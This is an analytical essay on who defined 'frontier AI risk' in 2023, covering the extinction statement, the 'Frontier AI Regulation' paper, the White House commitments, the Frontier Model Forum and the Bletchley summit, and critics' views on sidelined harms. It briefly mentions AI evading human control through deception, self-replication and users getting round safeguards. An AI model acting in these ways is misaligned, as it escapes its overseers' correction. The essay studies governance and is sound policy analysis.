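# Who defined frontier AI risk, and how that shaped later safety governance

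## What does it mean to frame a risk?

Governments and technology companies commonly use "frontier AI risk" to mean the severe harms that the most capable AI models might cause. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day, although the wording differs between documents. Discussion centres on catastrophes: an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a major cyberattack, or the loss of human control over AI. Between May and November 2023, the leading developers (the companies that train such models), researchers close to them, and the British and American governments set out an account of these dangers, referred to here as the early definition.

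Governments and companies have since built much on the early definition of frontier AI risk, including AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Critics object that this definition drew attention from other harms and excluded other people from the discussion. Many of them work in civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, trade unions and consumer bodies. Assessing their objection requires a few ideas from political science and sociology, most of which predate the technology.

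### One chatbot, three problems

Suppose a person asks a chatbot about mixing chemicals and gets accurate instructions for producing a poisonous gas. Someone breathes the gas and ends up in hospital. Everybody agrees on these facts.

A security official would probably describe a weapons problem. The culprit is a malicious user, helped by a model with dangerous capabilities. The people to consult are chemists and weapons specialists, and the remedy is to test models for these capabilities before release and restrict access to any that have them.

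A consumer lawyer would see a defective product. On that description, the company that sold the product is at fault, and the user's intent hardly matters, since a teenager cleaning a bathroom could have asked the same question. Product-safety engineers and judges know how to respond to defective products, with warnings, recalls and damages.

A trade unionist or a competition economist might worry much less about the chemistry than about a few companies deciding when a product is safe enough for millions of people, with no outsider able to overrule them. In this framing, concentrated corporate power is to blame, the relevant experts study markets and labour, and the remedies range from antitrust suits to binding public oversight.

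All three descriptions can be true at once, and a government could in principle act on all of them. But ministry staff and summit sessions are limited, so it matters which description officials have in mind when they draw up the programme.

### Frames

Each of the three descriptions is a frame. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition in *Framing* (1993). He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ..." so as to promote a particular reading of the matter. According to Entman, frames define a problem, diagnose its causes, morally judge whoever caused it, and suggest a remedy, though a text need not do all four.

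The moral judgement is the easiest of these to overlook. In the weapons description the attacker is wicked and the developer is at worst careless, while in the product description the developer is the wrongdoer and there may be no attacker.

To show how much wording can affect choices, Entman relied on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told subjects that a disease threatened to kill 600 people and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same options in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, 22 per cent chose the certain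 option.

That effect is large, but it comes from people answering a single question about an imaginary disease. Ministers, by contrast, have advisers, months to decide and interests of their own. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the audience. His warning applies to AI policy, where company statements about catastrophic risk are easy to collect, but it is much harder to show that an official changed course after reading one.

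His other main point is that frames also work by leaving things out. He observed that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news coverage offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, either war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and left out negotiation. Journalists did not treat arguments for negotiation as newsworthy, so the arguments won few supporters, and political elites felt no pressure to widen the discussion. A frame can also become part of the vocabulary. Once people widely accept a phrase such as "affirmative action", anyone who avoids it risks sounding ignorant or not being understood. "Frontier AI", which came into wide policy use in 2023, may work in a similar way, since even a critic of the idea has to use the term.

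*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts that frame AI in rival ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wants an internationally coordinated halt or strict regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen treats technology as the source of growth and regulation as the threat. The Distributed AI Research Institute, whose researchers put marginalised communities first, holds that people should be free to refuse a harmful system even when engineers can build it. None of the three matches the early definition, whose sponsors included companies that went on building the models. One text per camp is thin evidence, and manifestos tend to be extreme, but the comparison does show that informed people disagreed about what problem the same technology posed, so the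 early definition had competitors.

### Owning a problem and keeping others off the agenda

A group that frames a risk may not be able to make its frame the public one. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield called that ability "ownership". A group owns a public problem when it has the authority to define the problem and others turn to it for that definition. Gusfield developed the idea in *The Culture of Public Problems*, using the example of drink-driving in the United States. Law and research there focused on the drunken driver as a moral type, the "killer drunk". The same deaths could also have been attributed to the design of cars, or to bars that people could reach only by driving.

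Gusfield also separated causal responsibility (who or what causes the harm) from political responsibility (who must address it). Owning a problem differs from both: a developer could own the problem of chemical advice, in that everyone adopts its account of the problem, while malicious users are blamed and a security agency has the duty to act.

None of this implies that the harm is imaginary. In his review of the book, Barry Schwartz stressed that Gusfield did not deny that alcohol contributes to accidents or that action was needed. Likewise, saying that people chose to prioritize the danger of AI-assisted weapons does not deny that the danger is real, and they may have been right to prioritize it.

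Agenda-setting is influence over which problems people discuss and which options they consider before anyone makes a decision. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made it central to the study of politics in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960). According to a handbook chapter on his work, *E. E. Schattschneider*, his main contribution was to treat the "conflict of conflicts", the struggle over which disputes get onto a crowded agenda, as essential to policymaking. He also described a contest between those who want to keep an issue private and those who want to involve more people. In the chemical-advice case, a company that prefers a quiet software fix is trying to keep the issue private, while an injured family that goes to the newspapers is trying to involve more people.

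Two years later, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) used this to criticize how their colleagues measured power in *Two Faces of Power*. Robert Dahl had studied New Haven by asking who initiated and who vetoed proposals in actual decisions. By that test, a citizens' commission advising the mayor appeared virtually powerless, because it neither initiated nor blocked anything. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the same record could equally mean that the commission, or the interests it represented, was so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. They added that a dominant group may not know it is dominant if nobody has seriously challenged it.

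The argument is strong, but if silence can count as proof of power, it becomes very hard to refute. If labour questions are missing from the agenda of a meeting on AI, developers may have kept them off, officials may have anticipated the developers' wishes, or nobody may have thought of them. Only drafts, correspondence and participants' recollections can distinguish these explanations. Agenda-setting is a weaker charge than regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense.

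### Whose expertise counts

Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem often do not know what their own interests are. Peter Haas, a scholar of international relations, built his theory of epistemic communities on that observation. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Two chemists who disagree about the cause of a problem therefore do not belong to the same epistemic community, even if both are experts.

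The mechanism starts with uncertainty. Foreign ministry officials can't work out on their own how to respond to, for example, a suspected threat to the ozone layer, so they ask specialists. The specialists supply both data and an interpretation of it, which reflects their wider view of the world. If the advice proves useful, officials delegate work to them. Members of the specialist community then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, and their view becomes part of how those bodies operate. Haas pointed to cases in nuclear arms control, whaling, trade in services and ozone protection where such communities framed the issue at the outset, influenced the later negotiations, and secured their preferred outcomes while excluding others.

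*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied the theory to AI three years before the early definition. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, belonged to the community he described. He argued that AI researchers had succeeded partly because they intervened early, while the terms of debate were still open. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI with more than 8,000 signatures, and in his view that year's activism helped shape the ethical principles and national strategies that followed. He expected fewer opportunities for such influence as the terms became more fixed.

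But his "AI community" is very broad. It includes both the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, which works on keeping advanced systems under human control. Oldenburg and Papyshev assign concerns like these to opposing camps with different ideas of what causes harm. AI researchers in 2023 therefore probably formed at least two epistemic communities by Haas's strict definition. Both would have qualified as advisers on technical competence alone, so competence does not settle which one officials consulted.

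### Why early choices last

Path dependence occurs when an early choice becomes hard to reverse because later arrangements depend on it. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) complained that social scientists used the phrase loosely. He tied it to "increasing returns", a dynamic in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive.

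The simplest model is an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second is two in three; after two reds it is three in four. Over thousands of draws the proportion of red settles down, but nobody can predict where, because every proportion is equally likely at the start. Later draws have much less effect than early ones. When the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, a red draw raises the chance of red from 50 per cent to only about 50.5.

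Political arrangements involve people who invest. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008), a summary by an American open-government group of Pierson's later book, includes an illustration from the economist Douglass North: where institutions reward piracy, people will put their effort into becoming good pirates. The summary also lists four reasons why Pierson thought politics especially prone to such feedback. They translate readily to AI governance:

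- Political action is collective. An organisation gains little by pressing for a different approach unless others join it.
- Institutions are dense. Once a testing body, a company policy and a statute all refer to the same list of dangers, changing one means changing the others.
- Authority can increase inequalities of power. Those who hold official seats can help write the rules for the next round of seats.
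- Politics is complex and opaque. Voters cannot easily see whether a testing regime works, so a poor one may survive.

The main worry about a club approach, in which a small group starts to cooperate and admits others later, is that the founders may settle the club's purpose before the others join. But an arrangement that lasts isn't necessarily locked in, since it may survive because people still find it useful. Anyone who claims path dependence therefore has to identify the investment that makes the arrangement hard to change.

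### The chain under examination

Put together, these ideas give a causal argument with four links.

1. Those who define a risk select certain problems and leave others out.
2. The problems they select decide whose expertise counts.
3. Officials give seats to the people whose expertise counts.
4. The people in those seats build arrangements that are hard to change.

In the chatbot case, officials who define the risk as weapons invite weapons specialists and the developers' own safety staff, because these people can test a model for chemical knowledge. The invited experts set up a testing programme with laboratories, contracts and trained employees. Five years later, a consumer group that asks for an injury register has to compete with a programme that already has a budget.

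A definition of risk may not determine whom officials consult or what policy they adopt. They may adopt a broad definition and still consult narrowly, or consult widely and then ignore what they hear. Developers may also have had influence in government before anyone wrote a definition, and that influence could have shaped the definition, so the order of events matters.

### The rival explanation

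A simpler explanation than framing is that a few companies and states came to dominate safety governance because they have the most capable models, the computing power to train them and most of the people who know how. On this view, they would have dominated however the risk was defined. Governments cannot test a model without access to it, and an international agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without the countries that build it. If officials had called the chatbot case a product defect, they would still have needed the developer's records and engineers.

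The literature on experts gives this account some support. Haas conceded that how far states follow expert networks depends strongly on the distribution of power. He cited John Ikenberry's study of the post-war economic settlement, where agreement among specialists took effect only in areas away from political conflict. Belfield attributed AI researchers' success partly to their shared culture and partly to their bargaining power, since their employers were competing for scarce talent. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, said, "There aren't enough researchers to go around".

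Developers' concentrated capability explains why they were present better than it explains why others were absent. A company's computing power does not make it an authority on hospital injuries or wages. The value of a company's resources also depends partly on which definition of risk is accepted. If the main remedy is model testing, the key resource is access to the models, but if it is compensation, injury records and court judgments matter more. Both explanations may therefore be right, since capability could give developers leverage while the definition determines how much of the field they can influence.

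### Evidence that would separate them

The best test is to compare organizations that had no models. Small research institutes and rights groups have equally little computing power, so if officials admitted the institutes that shared the early definition and passed over rights groups that did not, capability cannot explain the difference. If officials admitted both or neither, capability becomes a more plausible explanation.

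Comparing places also helps. Haas and his contributors compared countries with and without an active expert community, and tracked policymakers' beliefs within one country over time. For AI, this means finding forums that dealt with the same few developers but started from a different definition of risk. The European Union's AI Act is a candidate, since Oldenburg and Papyshev trace its focus on present harms to critical scholarship. If the same companies dominated there on the same subjects, that would be strong evidence against the four-link chain.

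Shifts in power can also help test the two explanations. Haas argued that established cooperation can persist after the concentration of power behind it has faded. If path dependence is at work, the old list of dangers and the old membership should survive for some time after new developers or new countries reach the frontier. The rival explanation predicts that seats and priorities will soon change to reflect the newcomers.

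Documents can settle some of the remaining questions. A draft that changed after a company commented on it is direct evidence of influence. Similar wording from a company and a government is only suggestive, because both may have borrowed from the same researchers or reached the same view independently. Even a complete archive would not solve the New Haven problem, since officials seldom write down the proposals they decided not to make.

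## Who first defined frontier AI risk, and how?

Campaigners, researchers, companies and officials together wrote the early definition of frontier AI risk in a series of short documents between 30 May and 1 November 2023, sometimes reusing one another's phrases. They soon focused it on AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. They did not settle which models counted as frontier AI, or whether the definition included harms such as bias and disinformation.

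### A sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, an American non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale AI risks, released it on 30 May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and several professors at Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

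The organisers believed that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted worried experts to see how many others shared their view. It helped that the statement was only one sentence long. In March the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The May sentence contained no request to stop any work, so the head of a company building such models could sign it too. It does not mention frontier models, and in Entman's terms it is a thin frame, because it identifies a problem but no cause or culprit, and hardly any remedy.

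In its headline for *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The sentence that people signed didn't mention the harms AI was already causing, but in the press release the Center called it crucial to address those as well, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, counted misinformation among the immediate risks.

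The three chief executives also met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in May. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, the executives discussed with him how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. The history is partly a participant's account, because Markus Anderljung was also a lead author of the paper that gave frontier AI its first widely cited definition.

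### A class of models that could be dangerous

That paper appeared on 6 July. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is one that developers train on very broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The authors gave four examples of dangerous capabilities:

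- enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power
- evading human control through deception

"Frontier AI Regulation" deliberately defines frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities, because a regulator who waits for proof of danger may be too late. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, so developers may not know what a model can do until people use it. Safeguards can fail after release because users keep looking for ways around them. Models can also spread beyond their intended users. Meta meant LLaMA for approved researchers, but within a week of the announcement, users had posted the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites.

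The authors concluded that regulators should assume the next generation of state-of-the-art models might be dangerous. They suggested identifying such models initially by the computing power used to train them. They cited an estimate of 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps, which was perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model. By this reasoning, a model should be regulated because it may be dangerous, but nobody can observe the danger beforehand, so regulators have to rely on general capability or computing power as a proxy. Several later documents kept these proxies as criteria without mentioning the danger they were meant to indicate.

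The definition excludes some models already known to be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues described a narrow drug-discovery system that other researchers had instructed to find highly toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The system isn't frontier AI under the definition because it has only one use. Anderljung and colleagues thought existing law should already cover people who build dangerous narrow tools on purpose.

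"Frontier AI Regulation" conceded that its definition was too imprecise for regulators to use, and that models then on the market did not appear to have capabilities as dangerous as those it defined. It also called for urgent action on the risks of current systems, judged self-regulation insufficient, and discussed licensing developers.

Twenty-four people put their names to the paper. By the affiliations they gave, they divide as follows:

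| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| An AI developer only (OpenAI 3, Google DeepMind 2, Microsoft 1, Cohere For AI 1) | 7 |
| A university, with a tie to OpenAI as well | 2 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, alone or with another post | 4 |
| Other universities, think tanks and research bodies | 9 |
| The law firm Akin Gump | 2 |

Developers' staff were a minority of the authors but had a larger part in the drafting than their numbers suggest. "Frontier AI Regulation" credits Anderljung, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, both from OpenAI, with writing, research, convening and setting the paper's direction. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind was one of three others who helped set the direction. No author listed a trade union, consumer body or rights group as an employer. The paper also states that being listed did not commit authors or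 their employers to every claim.

### Where the term came from

Several writers in 2023 credited the phrase to the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* attributed "frontier AI" to OpenAI and the July paper. DailyAI's *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum* credited "frontier models" to the industry body the four companies founded later that month.

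Brigitte Nerlich searched news and academic databases for a blog post, Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), and found much older uses of the term. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that China's science minister wanted to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, *CIO Magazine* described China as leading in "frontier AI research". The earliest academic articles she found date from 2019 and were also by Chinese authors. One was about medicine, and another, which used the longer phrase "frontier artificial intelligence", was about finance.

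OpenAI therefore did not coin the phrase. In the older examples, however, "frontier" simply means advanced, with no suggestion of danger. Anderljung and colleagues introduced the use of the term for a class of potentially dangerous models, writing that they were focusing on "what we term" frontier AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher whom Nerlich quoted, also knew of no earlier proper definition, though he believed people had used the term before. Researchers or company staff may have used it in this sense earlier, in conversation or unpublished drafts.

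The mistaken credit is understandable, because OpenAI put *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) on its own website and GovAI also lists the paper as its own research. Ó hÉigeartaigh described the paper as written by a few people from OpenAI and "predominantly others". That is right by headcount, but it understates OpenAI's share of the drafting.

### The White House sets a moving threshold

On 21 July the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* says the White House coordinated the process. The published text does not identify who drafted it. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* considered the announcement notable because it explicitly targeted frontier models.

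A scope clause in the 2023 White House voluntary commitments limited the promises about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and other products as examples of that frontier. So on the day of the announcement, those promises covered no model that the public could use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) advised readers that the commitments applied only to the next generation of models and had no enforcement mechanism.

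Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The text for that round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. This extended the commitments to companies behind the industry frontier. A company well behind GPT-4 would now have to test its next model, even if that model was still behind GPT-4. Existing models remained exempt.

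Both texts required red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Testers were to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattack; a model's use of tools and ability to control physical systems; its capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. Other commitments covered privacy, child protection and ways to identify AI-generated images and sound, so the American list extended beyond catastrophic risk.

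Four of the five areas also appear in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, a paper OpenAI wrote for the British summit. OpenAI reported that outside testers had checked GPT-4 for "frontier risks" before its release, and named weapons, cyber risk, tool use and self-replication, but not bias. GPT-4 came out in March, so the tests preceded the White House text, and officials may have taken part of their list from them. The match is only suggestive, because government weapons and cyber specialists could have produced much the same items.

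### The companies form a club

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and whose abilities exceed those of "the most advanced existing models" (Anthropic, 2023). Taken literally, this definition excludes every released model, because a released model already exists. But members had to develop and deploy frontier models, so the founders presumably had their own latest and forthcoming products in mind.

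The companies wrote of "a wide range of potential risks" without listing dangers as the July paper had. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke of keeping AI under human control. The companies planned to research how to make models resist deliberate attacks, how models work internally and how to supervise them, with an early emphasis on a public library of tests.

The Forum also used the definition to decide who could join. Organisations without a frontier model, such as universities and trade unions, could advise the Forum or answer its consultations but couldn't become members. Such a restriction is normal for a trade body, and Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the Forum as perhaps the first true AI lobby. The founders promised an advisory board whose members would have diverse backgrounds, and said they would consult civil society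 and governments about the Forum's design.

### London uses two definitions

In a white paper in March, the British government proposed to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself and thought it premature to act specifically on foundation models, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. It then gave £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce to build national capability and encourage the adoption of safe and reliable models. In June Sunak announced the summit. His government also shifted the taskforce's focus towards safety under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the March letter calling for a pause.

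In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Officials defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models with dangerous capabilities "that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Nerlich noticed that this definition follows one in a GovAI post of 10 July by Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager. The two are almost identical, down to the order of the clauses. This is strong evidence that researchers' wording passed into a government text, but it does not show who introduced the wording or whether ministers considered it important.

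The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a scope note first published on 25 September, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and "match or exceed the capabilities" of the best models of the day. The note says this definition builds on those of "various civil society and corporate actors". The phrase about a variety of tasks matches the Forum's definition exactly, and the comparison with the most advanced models is close to the Forum's.

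Unlike the Forum's wording, the British phrase "match or exceed" includes the best models already on the market. In July Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, had called "frontier model" an undefinable, moving target that kept existing models out of regulation. The scope note partly met his objection, but the threshold would still shift as the best models improved. The definition itself also no longer required danger, so a model could qualify without posing any known threat.

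Officials chose two kinds of risk for the summit: misuse, for example in biological or cyberattacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. They also allowed for a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, which Anderljung and colleagues had left out. They left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to domestic policy. In Britain, domestic policy mainly meant the work announced in the March white paper. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, objected that the white paper made no regulatory changes.

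Early definitions of frontier AI risk differed on disinformation. Anderljung and colleagues counted the ability to produce highly persuasive disinformation among the capabilities that could make a model a frontier model. Less than three months later, British officials grouped misinformation with the societal risks that other bodies should handle.

The government's October papers were broader than the scope note. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes risks ranging from an existential threat to deepfakes that degrade trust in information. *AI Capabilities and Risks in UK* (2023), Job Market Monitor's repost of the government's material, puts digital risks first for the period to 2025, including fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images as well as cyberattacks.

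Officials also treated loss of control more tentatively than the choice of summit topics might suggest. They called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", in a passage copied into the GreaterWrong forum post *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI"*. For it to happen, AI systems would have to gain control over something with significant impact, such as military or financial systems.

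The UK government's main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, went to eight outside reviewers and carried a disclaimer that it represented neither government policy nor the reviewers' views. A companion report from the Government Office for Science (2023) drew on more than 50 experts, whom officials began consulting in April. Some British work on future risks therefore began before the extinction statement and the chief executives' visit.

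### What governments signed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters). The declaration focuses mainly on frontier AI, but the signatories covered more than the two topics in the scope note.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with benefits and rights. It says AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and welcomes existing work to protect human rights and promote inclusive growth. It also lists bias and privacy among the matters that need attention. Critics who describe the Declaration as exclusively about distant catastrophes leave out these points.

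The signatories then addressed frontier systems separately. They kept the British test of whether a system matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and noted particular risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They assigned "a particularly strong responsibility" to those developing frontier capabilities, in a paragraph that a blogger picked out as his main takeaway in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. The main tools were safety testing and evaluations. The signatories also said developers should be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control".

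The Declaration mentions bias and privacy as general concerns, but its passage on developers' responsibility focuses on dangerous capabilities. A government that wanted to act on discrimination could cite the Declaration in support, but would find less in it about who should do what. Even for frontier models, the signatories encouraged transparency but did not require it.

The discussions at Bletchley also went beyond the scope note. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Washington think tank CSIS, divides them into four subjects: misuse, unexpected capabilities, systems that escape control, and the effects of AI's spread through society, including bias, job losses and the concentration of wealth. According to Frank, the summit's record described current systems as relatively easy to control and not an existential risk.

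### The definitions side by side

In the table below, bold type marks wording that recurs in at least two of the documents.

| Document | Which models it covers | Which dangers it names |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May | No definition | Extinction |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | **Highly capable foundation models** that could have **dangerous capabilities** | Biological and chemical weapons, disinformation, cyberattack, evading control |
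| White House commitments, July | Generative models beyond the current industry frontier | Weapons, cyberattack, tool use, self-replication, bias |
| Frontier Model Forum, July | Large-scale models that **exceed the capabilities** of existing ones and **can perform a wide variety of tasks** | None in particular |
| UK taskforce, September | **Highly capable foundation models** that could have **dangerous capabilities** | Severe threats to public safety and global security |
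| White House commitments, September | Generative models beyond the company's own best | As in July |
| UK scope note, September | **Highly capable** general-purpose models that **can perform a wide variety of tasks** and match or **exceed the capabilities** of today's best | Misuse, loss of control |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | General-purpose models that match or **exceed the capabilities** of today's best | Misuse, loss of control, cyber and biotechnology risks; bias and privacy as wider concerns |

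The taskforce's wording goes back to researchers at GovAI, while the summit's is closest to the wording used by the companies' Forum. The documents have only a little in common. Every one that describes dangers in detail includes some form of weapons or cyber misuse and some version of the problem of control, though the White House approached control through self-replication. The documents differ most on bias and disinformation.

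### The same people in several places

A fairly small group of people supplied much of this material, and some of them held more than one position. Gillian Hadfield listed the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and OpenAI as her affiliations on the July paper. Yonadav Shavit, listed under Harvard, did the work as an OpenAI contractor. Hadfield and her co-author Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also signed the extinction statement. Other authors came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Belfield worked, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Tim Fist of CNAS recommended limits on the wide release of models that could threaten national security, in comments published three days after the White House announcement (CNAS, 2023).

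Some of the same people then advised the British government. Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, joined the taskforce and reviewed the October discussion paper. The reviewers also included Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, who co-wrote the July paper, and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, who had given feedback on the July paper and discussed it that summer at GovAI's webinar *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* Hogarth had written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race" to build artificial general intelligence.

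These overlaps are good evidence that the network had access to government, which fits Haas's account of how specialists gain posts there. They are weaker evidence that its members agreed, and lists of names cannot show that they shared enough beliefs to form an epistemic community. The circle around the paper included dissenters such as Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, who gave feedback on it and spoke at the webinar. Ritchie and colleagues cite him for the objection that frontier regulation would centralise power.

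### Definitions already on offer

Governments already had other accounts of what could go wrong with AI before they turned to frontier risk. In Britain, a parliamentary committee raised concerns about biased systems in 2016. In 2018 a House of Lords committee reported on bias, privacy and the market power of a few technology companies. It also considered superintelligent machines, but concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The government's 2021 AI strategy had much the same priorities and added disruption to the labour market, although it also proposed some future work on catastrophic risks.

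The European Union's draft AI Act sorted systems mainly by use, so a system for police work would face stricter rules than one with a harmless use. Anderljung and colleagues saw value in rules for particular sectors but thought such rules would miss some of the most severe dangers. A foundation model can end up in almost any product, and criminals who misuse it do not work in a regulated sector. They also avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the draft Act and other legislation used it for a broader group of models than they had in mind. The European Parliament added general-purpose systems to its version of the Act in June, so the two approaches were already converging.

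Consumer protection also had supporters. Damian Collins, a Conservative member of Parliament, argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe, instead of leaving users to prove they had been harmed. The March letter's organisers wanted liability rules for damage caused by AI. The Biden administration borrowed some of this language in its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which refers to companies' responsibility to make sure "their products are safe". The administration secured voluntary testing but no new right to compensation.

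Labour and civil rights groups had a longer list of priorities. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, suggested other priorities for the summit: electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and the risks to creators of intellectual property. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, held its own event on how AI was already changing jobs.

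Government continued to address these concerns. President Biden's executive order, issued around the time of the summit, covered discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers, as well as reporting duties for developers of the most advanced systems. In a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris described an older person who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

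## Did the definition draw attention away from other harms?

Vice President Harris's question in London implied that officials might be worrying about the wrong things. Some experts had already raised a similar concern in 2022, a year before the early definition. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, they thought stories about superintelligence and extinction were important but feared that these stories distracted the public from more pressing issues.

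Since 2023, critics have argued that governments and developers drew attention away from people AI was already harming by defining AI risk around the most capable models. Defenders of the definition reply that those models posed severe dangers that hardly anyone in government was working on.

### What critics think the definition hides

A week after the Bletchley summit, Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, described harms that he thought deserved more of the summit's attention. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, he pointed to systems that make damaging decisions about welfare payments and credit scores, Kenyan workers who earned $1.32 to $2 an hour labelling toxic text for ChatGPT, and a town in Chile where a Google data centre may worsen drought. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity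 Hype* adds wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography. All of these harms can occur without models more capable than those already in use.

Marsh did not object to governments studying speculative dangers, but he worried that organisations warning of catastrophes get publicity, and then influence, because catastrophes make good news stories. Many of these organisations already had money and connections to technology companies. He thought a government should act as a counterweight. The new AI safety institutes, for example, could audit a company's whole process of building a system, including its labour practices and use of data. They would waste that opportunity if they tested only for frontier dangers.

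Some harms are also hard to detect. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, describes a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that track race or gender. Because the software has no bug and has not been hacked, ordinary quality control and security testing may find nothing wrong. The applicant has to prove discrimination, which she cannot do if the system gives no reasons. Deepak P. would therefore require companies to disclose their code, training data and objectives, and the grounds for each decision. President Biden's executive order required developers to share safety results with the government, but that requirement would not help the applicant.

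A second complaint is that if the danger lies in the model, the people who built it count as the experts on it. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argued in an essay on frontier AI, power and the public interest that the summit's discussions about testing models before release left little room for more basic questions about who decides when and where companies deploy these systems, and who benefits. They also noted that politicians spoke of a turning point for humanity but produced only voluntary commitments and non-binding codes.

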